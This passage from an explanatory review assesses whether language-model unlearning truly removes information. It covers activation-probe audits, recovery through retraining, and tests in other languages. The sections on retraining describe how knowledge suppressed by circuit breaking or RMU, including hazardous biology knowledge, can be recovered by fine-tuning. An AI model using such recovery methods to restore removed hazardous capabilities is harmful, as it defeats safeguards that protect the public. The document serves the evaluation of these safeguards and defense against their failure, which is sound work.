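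The example also suggests a better target for unlearning, which is to raise the codelength to the reference value of 19.9 bits and no further. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, strong updates pushed the score on forgotten questions below that of a model trained without those questions, and also ruined performance on the data the model was meant to keep. An evaluator who looked only for the lowest score would have preferred the resulting models.

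### An audit of activations

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) examines the activations of unlearned models instead of asking the models questions. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes as a model processes a text. The paper uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether a text belonged to the data that the model was supposed to forget.

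The experiments used two standard benchmarks: TOFU, which contains profiles of 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which contains BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. Five unlearning methods were applied to a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After unlearning, probes could still pick out the texts the Llama model was meant to forget, even with methods that appeared successful judging by the model's outputs.

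To compare each model before and after unlearning, the researchers used partial information decomposition. This divides what two sources reveal about a target into the part that only the first source contains, the part that only the second contains, the part that both contain, and the part that appears only when someone combines them. The sources here are the activations before unlearning, B, and after it, U. The target Y is the label. Two equations connect the parts to mutual information:

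I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both

I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both

Goel and colleagues call the information only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the information in both models "residual knowledge". The equations determine these values only once someone measures one of the parts. The researchers trained two probes, one on each model's activations, and pushed them to make the same predictions. They estimate residual knowledge as the entropy of the label minus the average codelength of the true label under the two probes. This estimate is a lower bound, because better classifiers might find more information that the two models share.

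The table shows the results for Llama on TOFU. Forget quality is TOFU's own score, which compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. Higher scores are better. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
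| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest. NPO and SimNPO train the model to avoid the answers it should forget. RMU pushes the model's activations on topics to be forgotten toward a random direction.

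All of these figures measure information about a label with two values, so, as with membership inference, none can exceed 1 bit. A model that kept every fact in the profiles and a model that kept only the authors' names could both score a full bit, so a residual of 0.41 bits does not mean that the model kept 0.41 bits of an author's profile.

The absolute values also look unreliable. The sum in the last column should equal I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for all five methods, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This 0.26-bit spread is at least as large as the residual knowledge reported for NPO, SimNPO and RMU. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy, since it was the same for all three models on both benchmarks.

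As a control for the TOFU results, Goel and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the forgotten authors. Its residual knowledge was only 0.002 bits, so the probes were not simply picking up differences in style between the two groups. The MUSE results lack this control, and the news articles or passages from novels could differ from the comparison texts in ways that a probe can detect without any memorization.

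Residual knowledge also helped predict whether attacks would recover the forgotten data. Its correlation with the success of two attacks was between 0.45 and 0.71 across the three models, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference score. Because residual knowledge is a lower limit, it can justify rejecting an unlearning attempt when it is high, but not accepting one when it is low.

### Recovery by retraining

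If a model cannot use information it has stored, retraining may make that information usable again. An evaluator who retrains a model has to account for what the retraining data supplies. Suppose a developer unlearns the codes of 1,000 clinics, and an evaluator then retrains the model on 20 of them. If the model then recites 600 of the other 980 codes, it can't have derived them from the 20, because a machine picked each code independently. At least about 11,900 bits must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

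Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based their test on this principle. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. In min-entropy terms, the loss is −log₂ 0.88, or less than 0.2 bits per question, whichever baseline the evaluator counts as zero bits. The earlier model with 70% accuracy would return to about 62%.

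Part of such a gain could come from practice with the question format, so the evaluator should give the reference model the same retraining. If the reference model's accuracy rises from 30% to 35%, the baseline becomes 35%, and the model at 62% still retains at least 0.8 bits per question. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts came from a short additional round of training than when they came from the main training. The model learns about TOFU's invented authors in such a round, so results on that benchmark may be too optimistic.

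#### Retraining on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test with text unrelated to the questions. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, training it to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. This suppressed the answers about as well as filtering did. They then trained the models on Wikipedia articles. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its ability to answer the questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking had left the information in the weights, because the filtered models did not learn the answers from the same articles.

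In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in networks small enough for them to read the stored rules directly from the weights. Each network learned to answer "yes" when every input in at least one of several groups was on. The researchers made it forget the rule for one group, then trained it further on examples of the other groups, which shared no inputs with the forgotten one. The forgotten rule came back in 46% of the experiments that used gradient ascent to remove it, and in 83% of those that subtracted the weight changes associated with the rule.

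The researchers counted the forgotten rule as recovered if the network recognized 80% of the cases the rule covered. A network that had only become more inclined to answer "yes" could also meet this threshold. The weights are more convincing evidence, because they moved almost exactly back along the path that unlearning had taken. When the researchers instead trained a new network to imitate the old one on only the permitted data, unrelated training never brought the rule back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless training data can also bring back forgotten content in language models, and attributes this mainly to their similar syntax.

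#### Retraining on the hazardous topic itself

The evidence is much weaker when the retraining data contains the answers. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on the papers on which the WMDP-Bio questions were based. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one, whereas circuit breaking failed after a small amount of this training. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the same work, describes the aim as resistance to such attacks rather than robustness, because the researchers expect that enough good data would overcome any filter.

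The improvement does not show that the filtered models already held the information, because the papers could have supplied it. The 305 million tokens cover two passes through the papers, so about 150 million are distinct. At 1 bit per token, they supply about 150 million bits, while answering all 868 robust questions correctly requires at most 1,736 bits. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes the same objection to many published tests and proposes that evaluators add as little new information as possible to the model.

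The amount of retraining can still be a useful measure of how much work an attacker has to do. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training data from models with up to 1 billion parameters. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, the results were:

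| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering single tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent on some of the removed ones during training | 2,090,000 |

RMU, which left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues, made the attacker's work only about 50% longer than document filtering alone did.

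These numbers don't measure missing knowledge in bits. 100,000 tokens of medical papers can't replace all the facts in the about 4 billion tokens that the filter removed. The filtered model had learned a good deal of medicine from the remaining text, and it could probably close much of the gap by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. The high figure in the last row also doesn't show that the weights hold less information. That model is the only one of the four that processed removed documents during its main training. It did so by gradient ascent, which can leave a readable trace, as the cabinet code shows.

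### Other languages and other question formats

An evaluator can also check for surviving information without retraining by asking the questions differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated the TOFU questions into four other languages. They made a Llama 3 model forget a group of authors in English and then tested it in each language. It passed TOFU's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed when the same Hindi questions were in their usual script. Forgetting in Hindi did not carry over reliably to the other languages. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar failures in other studies, and that unlearning in one language can strengthen harmful content in another.

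The criterion does not directly establish Lizzo and Heck's conclusion that the information was still accessible. An unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between it and a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. It can fail because it retains the facts or because unlearning has damaged it. In the same study, a model whose general ability fell to zero after gradient ascent failed the test by an enormous margin. To show that a model retained a fact in Hindi, the evaluator would have to report how many Hindi questions both it and the reference model answer correctly.

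Khan and colleagues compared unlearned models with a reference model on questions about images. After they changed the order of the answer options, unlearned models still answered 25% of the forgotten questions in one benchmark, compared with 6% for the reference model, an advantage of about 2 bits per question. Among 170 unlearned models that had kept their general ability, unlearning had moved the scores closer to those of the reference model in 132, but had moved the activations farther away in 159. A model's scores can therefore become more like the reference model's without its activations doing the same. The activations alone can't prove that the forgotten data is still there, since two models can differ inside for many reasons.
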